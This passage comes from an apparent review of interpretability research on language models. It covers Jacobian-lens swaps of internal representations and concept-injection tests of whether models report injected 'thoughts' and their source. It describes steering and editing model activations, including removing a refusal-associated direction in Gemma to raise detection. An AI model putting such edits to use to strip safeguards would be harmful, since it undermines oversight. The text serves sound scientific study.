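Researchers could test the two accounts on cases where a model calls a blue banana yellow. If the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found bring in prior knowledge, setting them to zero should change the answer to "blue." If the heads only carry the instruction to answer about the usual color, the answer should stay "yellow," because the plain question contains no such instruction. Lietzow and colleagues excluded these failures from their analysis. They propose a related experiment combining both questions with both versions of the picture, to see whether the heads have a larger effect in a real conflict than the question and the picture would produce separately.

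## When the report follows the edit and other behavior does not, 2026

After reading a Spanish passage, a model can name the language when asked, and it can continue the passage in Spanish. These two abilities might depend on the same representation of the language or on separate ones. The experiments on Othello-GPT scored only moves, and those on vision-language models scored only answers, so neither could show which is true.

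In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) scored a model's reports and its other behavior under the same edit. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French," it reported that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish.

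### A direction for every word

The edit uses a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in the residual stream. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes spread. Let **h** be the activation at layer ℓ and one token position. A slight change to **h** alters the residual stream at the last layer, both at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final activation changes for a small change in each coordinate of **h**. The researchers averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

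J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**.

The model scores words by multiplying its final activation by a matrix W. Each row of W·J_ℓ is therefore one word's direction at layer ℓ, which the researchers call the word's lens vector.

The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text. It leaves a general tendency to produce the word, which may not affect the current output. For example, when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8."

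Lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance.

To exchange a source word s for a target word t, they place the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate

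c = V⁺**h**
**h**′ = **h** + V(σ(c) − c).

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of s and t in the activation, and σ swaps those two amounts. The pseudoinverse is needed because lens vectors for related words overlap, and measuring each word separately would count the overlap twice. Written out, the edit is

**h**′ = **h** + (c_s − c_t)(**v**_t − **v**_s).

If the activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 units of "French," the swap subtracts 2.5 units of the "Spanish" vector and adds 2.5 units of the "French" vector. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. If the activation contains neither word, the two amounts are nearly equal and the swap changes almost nothing.

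### A Spanish passage and a French answer

In the main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used short passages that do not contain the name of the language they are written in. They gave the model several tasks about each passage and applied the swap to the question's tokens. The table shows the results for one Spanish passage.

| Task | Without the swap | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
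| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on nearly every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The language's name appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in every condition, so the model seems to have represented the language by name even when it was only continuing the text.

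Editing the model's internal representation of the language changes the report but not the continuation, which shows that the two depend on different information. Translating the passage into French could not show this, because it would change both. In terms of the toy models above, the same network behaves like model A when it names the language and like model B when it continues the text.

The answers about the author and the currency follow from the edited language, so the swap did more than make the word "French" more likely. The continuation is also a useful control, because some French would probably have appeared there if the swap had simply made French text more likely.

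The swap changed activations only at the question's tokens. The passage's tokens kept their original activations, including any "Spanish" the lens would find in them. A model can continue a Spanish text by attending to its words, and can detect a French sentence by comparing it with the sentences around it. It might do both with the same kind of representation that the swap changed, but read it from the passage instead of the question. The different results would then come from where the model reads the language, not from a separate way of encoding it.

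Another weakness of the test with the inserted sentence is that a model inclined to answer "yes" would give the same result. Passages without an inserted sentence would make a good control. It would also help to know how much the swap raised the probability of French words in the continuation, because an edit can change the scores but not the output, as with model B.

### A line break that doesn't follow the count

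A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed length, which a model can continue properly only if it tracks how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. This time they applied the swap at every token position, replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The results for one passage are below.

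| Task | Numbers in the lens readouts | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the length's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern was similar across eleven passages, with the stated length following the swap while the line break did not. For this passage, the answer exactly consistent with the edit would be 66, so the edit moved the count only roughly as intended. That error doesn't change the answer to the first-letter question, because every number in the sixties begins with S. The model never outputs the number, so its answer to this question also shows that the swap affected a further step of reasoning.

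Because the swap covered every position, the model could not have used an unedited number word from elsewhere in the text. But the continuation task had almost no number words to edit, so by the formula above, the swap left the activations nearly unchanged. The result shows that the model can place a line break without representing the length in this form, but not that it had an edited count available and did not use it.

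Swapping "Spanish" for "French" throughout the passage and the question would combine the strengths of the two experiments. In the first, the edited word was present during the continuation, but the researchers edited only the question. In the second, they edited every position, but the relevant words were absent.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. On summarization and translation, the edited Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller, unedited Claude Haiku 4.5.

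The researchers did not remove vectors for words that were already among the model's ten most likely next words. This partly protects ordinary text continuation, although the model still failed the two-step questions with the same protection. The test supports the claim that many tasks don't need the J-space, but it doesn't specifically test the language of a passage.

### Asking can create the representation

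The line-length readouts also show that a question can change what the model represents. They contained numbers only when the task required the model to state the length or reason about it. In another comparison, the researchers put different questions before the same passage, whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. It did appear, at three positions in the passage, when the question asked for the part of speech.

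If asking a model for a line's length leads it to encode that length as a word, editing that encoding shows only what the report depends on. The model may have used a different code for the length before anyone asked.

More evidence for separate codes comes from instructions to imagine something false. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The amount of "Python" along the lens vectors rose sharply. They also built a probe for the code's real language and removed the probe's J-space part. Its reading hardly changed with the instruction, but it did change when the code really was Python. They found the same difference for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction seems to have changed the words the model had ready to use, but not its underlying representation of the text.

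### How much the lens builds in

The lens vectors are, by definition, directions that make words more likely, so they are guaranteed to have some influence on reports. The question is how much of the evidence remains after accounting for this.

In the simplest experiment, the model has to think of a sport and then name it. It would normally say "soccer," but after a swap it says "rugby." Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, considers whether the J-space supplies the answer or only records a decision made elsewhere. It argues that if the J-space were only a record, editing it would not have changed the answer.

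That argument is weak for vectors chosen this way, because adding a direction that generally makes the model say "rugby" would probably have some effect even if the model had made its choice through a different mechanism. As with model E, an edit can work at a place that doesn't normally carry the information.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens vectors have a special role by measuring concepts in a different way. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

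The table gives the results for naming an item and for a similar test on two-step questions. In the naming test, success means the target word moved into the model's five most likely answers. In the two-step test, it means the model's top answer became the one implied by the swapped concept.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
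| J-space part of the separately measured concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Much of the contrast between 59% and 5% follows from the method. The remainder excludes the directions that best promote the relevant words, so it should promote them less. The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, so rescaling makes it roughly four times larger relative to the remainder than it was. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect at equal length, not which contributes more in an ordinary run.

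A direction might have little effect on the word "rugby" in most texts but a strong effect when the model is choosing a sport. The 5% figure suggests that the remainder contains few such directions. The threshold is also lenient, because a word can enter the top five without becoming the answer.

The last row of the table is a *clamping* control. The researchers swapped the remainder while holding the relevant lens amounts at their values from an unedited run, so that later layers couldn't write the concept back into the J-space. This removed the remaining effect in the naming test, and they conclude that the remainder had produced that effect through the J-space.

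That conclusion is weak for naming because the clamp covered every layer. In the last layers, the lens vectors almost coincide with the directions the model uses to score its next word, so holding the amount of "rugby" fixed there nearly fixes the word's final score. The clamp would then block "rugby" however the model had arrived at it.

The two-step questions give a better test because the swapped concept usually isn't the answer. In the spider example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6." The clamp holds the concept's words fixed but doesn't prevent the model from producing a new number. Clamping reduced the remainder's success rate from 28% to 6%, which is good evidence that the remainder also acts mostly through the lens directions. However, the clamp can cover up to 25 related words, which may include the answer for some questions.

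Another possibility is that the lens vector for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6," so the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the concept with swaps of the answer, starting at different layers. If the concept swap only inserted the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which supports the view that the model takes a real intermediate step in the two-step questions. The researchers did not report this comparison for the language experiment, where swapping in "French" might also insert "Hugo" or "Bonjour" by association.

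Gurnee and colleagues' evidence about the model's weights has a similar problem. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers take this as a sign that many parts of the network read from the lens vectors. In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) point out that we should expect the lens to select influential vectors. The vectors' influence may therefore not show that they belong to one system.

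The split between reports and other behavior is harder to explain by the lens vectors simply being good at producing words. If that were the explanation, they should also affect a continuation, since it consists of words too. The definition of the lens doesn't predict that the model would name French but keep writing Spanish. The main doubts about that result are about where the edit was made and the small sample.

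### When the report survives and other behavior changes

The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether a model can deliberately avoid an answer that the text suggests. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model descriptions, such as one of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one.

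Researchers removed the lens vector for the implied word, "France," in either the early or the late part of the range where the lens gives meaningful readouts. Removing it late made the model less likely to say "France," whether it was told to name the word or to avoid it. Removing it early barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it.

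The test used 63 descriptions on which the model initially did well at both tasks. Selecting such cases can exaggerate a later decline, because some of the initial successes may have been lucky. As a check, the researchers made an equally large change using another word from the same category, and avoidance worsened significantly less.

A report can stay the same after an edit even though the edited representation affects something else the model does. An experimenter who asked only for the country's name would conclude that the early representation of "France" doesn't matter.

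### What counts as automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks such as continuing a passage *automatic*, and ones such as naming its language or an author *flexible*. They propose that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones do not. They also suggest defining "automatic" in a language model as not needing the J-space. Under that definition, the proposal can't be wrong, because any task the model can still do after the edit counts as automatic.

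The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. In one of their examples, the model has to add, double and add again to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping the lens vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is correct for 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the 7 in the final addition made the expected answer much more likely, but still not the most likely one. It isn't obvious why the first addition should be more automatic than the last.

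A swap can also fail because the lens vector doesn't match the representation the model uses. The researchers tested swaps with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as a country's capital, language or continent. At normal strength, the swap produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that the lens misses. The results are consistent with either explanation, and the same uncertainty applies to the line break.

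Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This is good evidence for a common format, but it doesn't show how many copies of the representation there are. The researchers made the swap at every token position and in many layers, so separate copies that used the same direction would all have changed. In its summary, Anthropic takes the result as proof of a single shared representation, arguing that with separate copies for capitals, languages and continents, one edit could have changed only one answer.

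### The limit of single words

The basic lens has a vector for each token, so it can miss concepts whose names the model splits into several tokens. "Photosynthesis," for example, appears only as the fragment "phot." Butlin and colleagues add that the vocabulary has separate entries for "Dog," "DOG" and the French "chien," while the model's concepts may not match these entries. A set of directions based on tokens could therefore include only some of what the model uses for reasoning.

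Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in this version changed the stated nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. The extended version has its own faults, such as a tendency to show the final answer before the intermediate steps.

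A list of active words also doesn't show how they fit together. A readout with "red," "green," "cube" and "ball" doesn't show which object is red. If the input contained a red cube and a green ball, swapping "red" and "green" at every position would turn red into green wherever red was stronger and green into red wherever green was stronger. The model might then report a green cube and a red ball. To change only the cube, an experimenter would have to limit the swap to the right tokens or edit the binding between object and color.

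### Outside views and replication

The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, many specialized processes in the brain work separately, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared system that all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the swap as "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists." They compare the gap between reports and other behavior with findings in people, such as visual illusions that change what someone says they see but don't always change how they move their hand.

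Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences between the brain and a transformer. Loops of activity sustain information in the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Their commentary is not fully independent of the study, because their exchanges with the Anthropic team led to several of the experiments. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and the evidence about reports doesn't depend on the answer.

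Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that the model can report and reason with some representations more easily than others. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, because different ones might influence the model through separate mechanisms. The language and line-length results fit either possibility.

Both results come from very few passages. Even if all eight language passages had followed the swap, a standard 95% confidence interval would include a true success rate as low as 63%. For eleven out of eleven, the lower limit would be about 72%. The samples are large enough to show that a model's reports and its other behavior can respond differently to the same edit, but too small to show how often this happens or which kinds of information it affects.

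Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to replicate the findings. Neel Nanda, whose work on Othello-GPT and activation patching appears above, contributed a commentary that includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Anthropic has also released code for the lens and worked with Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, on a demonstration with open models. Other researchers can now repeat the Spanish–French test on many more passages and edit the passage's tokens as well as the question's.

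## Whether the model reports edited content as seen, 2025 to 2026

Savietto and colleagues' edit succeeded in making a model describe a photographed red rose as blue. But the model also made a mistake, because it reported the edit as part of the photograph. It could have answered that the rose was red and that something else in its processing indicated blue.

Experimenters can therefore check whether a report about edited content names the content and whether it gives the right source. For example, an experimenter might add a steering vector for "dog" while a model receives a plain gray picture.

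| What the model reports | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a dog | Right | Wrong |
| Someone injected the idea of a dog | Right | Right |
| Someone injected the idea of an apple | Wrong | Right |
| The picture is empty and nobody injected anything | Missing | Missing |

In the experiments above, including the swaps along Jacobian-lens directions, researchers scored the content a model reported without asking the model where it came from. Researchers began to ask for both in experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal states.

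### Concept injection and grounding

The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; results first released in 2025). Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

Lindsey made the vector for a word such as "bread" from the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread," as Gurnee and colleagues later did for their concept vectors. He then used *concept injection*, adding the vector to the residual stream at one layer from just before the question through the reply.

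He set four criteria for an introspective report:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training gives an accurate but ungrounded report.
- **Internality.** The dependence doesn't run through the model's own earlier words. A model that has written three sentences about bread can infer its obsession by reading them.
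- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state before describing it. If an injection makes "love" the likeliest next word, a model may write "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything beforehand.

An edit most directly tests grounding, which the experiments on colors and board games also required. But grounding doesn't show whether the model identifies the source of the content correctly, because "I see bread" can depend on the injection just as much as "someone injected bread." The fourth criterion comes closer to showing this, but Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for it.

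A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly in a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model.

The yes-or-no question matters because a vector for "bread" promotes the word "bread," but there is no obvious reason for it to promote "yes." To check whether it did, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model didn't say "yes" more often. He also tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming an injection. The success rate with this prompt was 18% over 50 trials.

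Some failures already involved the source of the injected content. After an injection of "ocean," the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With stronger injections, it sometimes claimed to sense things, such as a speck of dust.

Lindsey tested whether models can distinguish thoughts from text by injecting a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injection had not overwritten the text. But each question specified which source to use, so the model never had to decide where the injected concept had come from.

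In another experiment, Lindsey did change the model's judgment about where a word came from. He wrote an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own more often when he had injected the word's concept into its activations before the reply. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect.

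### Noticing an injection without naming it

Later work found the same ability in open models, but they often detected an injection without naming it correctly. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Gemma-3-27B. They suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named it correctly rose only from 4.6% to 24.1%.

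The ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Before them, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the rates with and without an injection first differed after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two much larger open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named no more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses the concept.

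Wrong guesses alone can't establish this, because any trial in which the model did identify the content would count as a correct answer. The researchers' other tests provide stronger evidence. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming fell sharply, which suggests much of the naming came from the vector promoting the word during the reply. In another test, they put the injected word into the conversation beforehand. This raised correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, whereas detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer.

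A success on Lindsey's test could therefore combine a general sense that something has changed with ordinary steering toward the right word. His order of scoring makes steering a less likely explanation for the "yes," but steering could still explain the name.

### Answering "yes" for another reason

Unrelated factual questions are a weak control for a tendency to say "yes," because a bias that changes an uncertain answer may not change one the model is sure of, such as whether people can breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that closely resembled the real one. In one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It also said "yes" 16.3% of the time to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow.

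At many layers, the model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, so a "yes" at those layers is poor evidence of introspection. At the layers the researchers selected as better, the real question produced more "yes" answers than any of the controls, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the result.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on how far an injection pushes the model along a single "yes" direction. If so, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple push toward "yes," although a general detector of unusual activity could produce it.

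In most of these tests, the vector is still present when the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before questioning the model. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the activations stored from that exchange.

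With a plain prompt, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it changed more on the confusing questions than on the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore be a shift in answers the model is unsure of.

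The model could also pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Its choices carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, although it never identified "cats" or "bread." A general push toward answering "yes" couldn't explain this result. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, the result may show only that the concept persisted in the stored activations, not that the model recognized it as injected.

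One of the prompts used by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that researchers had retrained its weights to favor a concept. With the explanatory document, the model's accuracy was 84% under this false account and 70% under the true one, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model could report that something had happened without being able to tell what. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models couldn't reliably distinguish edits to their activations from matched changes to the input text.

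### A gray picture and an injected object

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on *reality monitoring*, psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. Each model saw a picture, which gave it a definite source for a concept other than injection. The study varied the picture and the injected concept independently. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject thoughts and that an injected thought was separate from the picture. The model then had to fill in three fields: the main object it saw, "yes" or "no" for an injected thought, and one word naming the thought.

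In the main condition, the picture was uniformly gray. The researchers added the concept's direction **v**, scaled to length 1, at the few tokens that open the model's reply and at every token it generated:

**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖**v**.

With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation **h**. A report counted as *clean* if the model said "yes," named the right thought and did not list it as something it saw. The table gives results for Gemma-3-27B with the injection at layer 37 of 62.

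| Picture and injection | Model reports an injection | Clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Gray picture, concept injected | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Gray picture, random direction of the same length | 0% | 0% |
| Picture of another object, concept injected | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| No injection | 3 of 972 trials | – |

The researchers chose the layer and strength using 50 of the 150 concepts. The clean rate on the other 100 was 33.0%, so this choice did little to inflate the result. Injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions, though this is a weak control.

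Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the vector simply made the model write the word. They gave the same injection but asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. Gemma named the injected concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% in the main task, where it was asked about an injected thought. The 31.3% is lower than the 34.7% given for the main task because it excludes words that only have a similar meaning.

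Of the five models that followed both prompts, only Gemma did better when asked about thoughts. This is good evidence against plain steering, but the two prompts may differ in how easily weak steering can change the answer. Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite pattern, with 21.3% on the "first word" prompt and 0.7% in the main task. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials but gave a clean report with the exact word in only 3.3%, much like the text models that detected an injection without naming the word.

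### When a thought becomes something seen

With the gray picture and α = 0.2, Gemma listed the injected concept as a visible object in 34 of 150 trials (22.7%), compared with 52 clean reports. The rate rose with injection strength, from zero at half this strength to 51% at twice this strength.

A real object in the picture almost eliminated clean reports, as the table shows. The model usually named the visible object correctly but detected the injection much less often. Photographs also reduced clean reports, from 41.7% on the gray picture to 1.9%. When the researchers injected at layer 33, detection stayed at about 45% with another object visible. In 9% of these trials, the model correctly separated the two, for example listing a laptop as seen and an airplane as the thought.

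To find out at which layers the picture interferes, they replaced its visual tokens with those of the gray picture from a chosen layer onward. As in the DeepStack experiments, two versions of a picture conflict, but here one replaces the other partway through the network. Replacement from layer 5 or 15 brought clean reports back to about 33%. Replacement from layer 25 or later left them below 3%, and the model now listed the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. By then, the information that the picture showed an object had apparently already reached the rest of the network. With the object itself gone, the model may have reported the injected concept in its place.

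LLaVA-1.5-7B's clean rate, by contrast, rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when another object was visible. Perhaps the real object filled the field for what the model saw, leaving the injected concept for the other field. The model also reported injections on 28 of 151 unedited trials, so its reports are less trustworthy.

A model can also report an injected thought when nothing was injected. With a reworded prompt, Gemma did this for 93% of ordinary object pictures. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

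Even small changes to the prompt changed where the model said the concept came from. Removing the statement that a thought is separate from the picture lowered clean reports from 34.7% to 10.0% and raised reports of the concept as visible from 23% to 65%. When the prompt asked about the injection before the picture, there were no clean reports. The activations contained the same concept each time, so a test with a single prompt is weak evidence of whether a model keeps track of where content came from.

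### Injecting at image tokens and at answer positions

The same study also injected concepts into the visual tokens. Directions made from text had no concept-specific effect there, so the researchers made different ones from the visual tokens for a picture of each concept. The table shows some of the results for Gemma, again with a gray picture.

| Where and what the researchers injected | Concept listed as seen | Model reports an injection | Clean report |
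|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, layer 5, visual direction, α = 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21, visual direction, α = 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21, random direction, α = 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% | – |
| Answer positions, layer 37, text direction, α = 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Injecting content at the image tokens tests whether the model treats that content as part of the picture. If the edit imitates a picture of a dog well, later layers receive roughly what they would from a real one, and "dog" in the first field is the answer consistent with the edit. The model could identify the true source only if the edit left some trace that a picture wouldn't.

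An injection at answer positions adds the concept only while the model writes its report, so the visual tokens still encode plain gray. Because the model can use them to check whether the picture contains a dog, calling the dog visible is a clearer failure to distinguish the injected concept from the image. But the injection also acts where the model generates its words, so the "first word" comparison is necessary here.

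The rows differ in direction, layer and strength as well as position, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of position. Visual directions at answer positions in layer 37, for example, produced only 4.7% clean reports. The random-direction result suggests that the model can detect a disturbance among the visual tokens, but the random direction was four times as strong as the visual direction at that layer. A random direction at α = 0.2 would be a fairer comparison.

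### Captions and yes-or-no questions

Injected objects also appeared in ordinary descriptions when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. For each of 108 photographs, the researchers chose an object that the photograph's labels didn't list. They asked Gemma either to caption the picture in one sentence or to say whether the object was in it.

Adding the absent object's visual direction to the image tokens raised the share of captions that mentioned the object from 0% to 87%. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Injections at answer positions were less effective, with 5% of captions mentioning the object at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. Injecting random directions or unrelated concepts never made the model mention the chosen object.

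The yes-or-no answers changed much less. Gemma wrongly said the object was present for 7% of photographs without an injection and for 12% to 19% with one. Injecting unrelated concepts or random directions had similar effects, so this small increase wasn't specific to the injected object.

If the model had represented the pizza as it would a real one, it should have reported it both in the caption and when asked. When an object really was present, the model answered "yes" for 96% of photographs. The direction was the same at all 256 image tokens, whereas a real pizza would occupy only some of them and have edges and surroundings. The answer to a question that names the pizza may depend on those details, while a caption may depend only on the most prominent concept. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Checking the edit only with yes-or-no questions would have missed most of its effect.

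### Components that hold back a report

A model can answer "no" even when its activations contain information about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the probability of "yes" implied by the activations at each layer. After an injection, that probability came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Like any probe, this method doesn't show what causes the answer.

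*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to find the components that control such reports in three text models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers labeled ten tokens in the prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the changed token or answer "none." A bias toward reporting an injection could make the model give a label more often, but it couldn't help the model choose the right one.

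The models chose correctly in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over several sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten options. Injecting random directions gave accuracy no better than chance. Writing the concept's name at one of the marked positions, with no injection, also gave low accuracy, so the models weren't just picking out an odd word. However, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and false alarms were sometimes common. With one set of shuffled labels, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of unedited trials.

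Zou and colleagues then used activation patching on attention heads at the final token. In the middle layers of each model, they found 32 *gate heads* that affect whether it reports a position, and in a later layer, one or two *router heads* that help determine which position it reports. When they combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their values from an unedited run suppressed reports even when the router heads still encoded a position.

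The model can therefore answer "none" even when it has internal information about where the injection was. The task doesn't include questions about what the concept was or whether it came from a picture, so the same heads may not control those answers.

In the vision-language study, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to open such a gate. They found a direction at layer 45 that separated trials leaning toward "yes" from those leaning toward "no." When they added it on concepts they hadn't used to find it, the effect depended on the prompt.

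| Prompt | Effect of adding the "yes" direction |
|---|---|
| Asks about the injection first | Reports rise from 0% to 80%, clean reports reach 38.7% |
| Standard prompt | False alarms reach 83% |
| Adapted from Lindsey, without the separation sentence | Reports rise to 39%, clean reports stay at 2.7% |

In the first case, the concept seems to have been available to the model even though it answered "no." In the last, the model still listed the concept as visible in 49% of trials, so being more willing to say "yes" didn't correct its account of where the concept came from. Failing to report an injection and misattributing its content therefore look like different failures.

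The first result is less conclusive than it appears because the injected concept vector was still active when the model was forced to say "yes" and then name a thought. The vector may have made the concept's name a more likely answer. The low naming rate on the "first word" prompt is evidence against this explanation, but that prompt did not first make the model say it had an injected thought. Removing the vector after the "yes" would be a better test.

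### Asking can change the state

A report that responds to an edit may still be a poor measure of the state a researcher wants to know about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight text models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, at every turn of 100 conversations. They also trained a probe for each of the four states, which gave 32 combinations of model and state.

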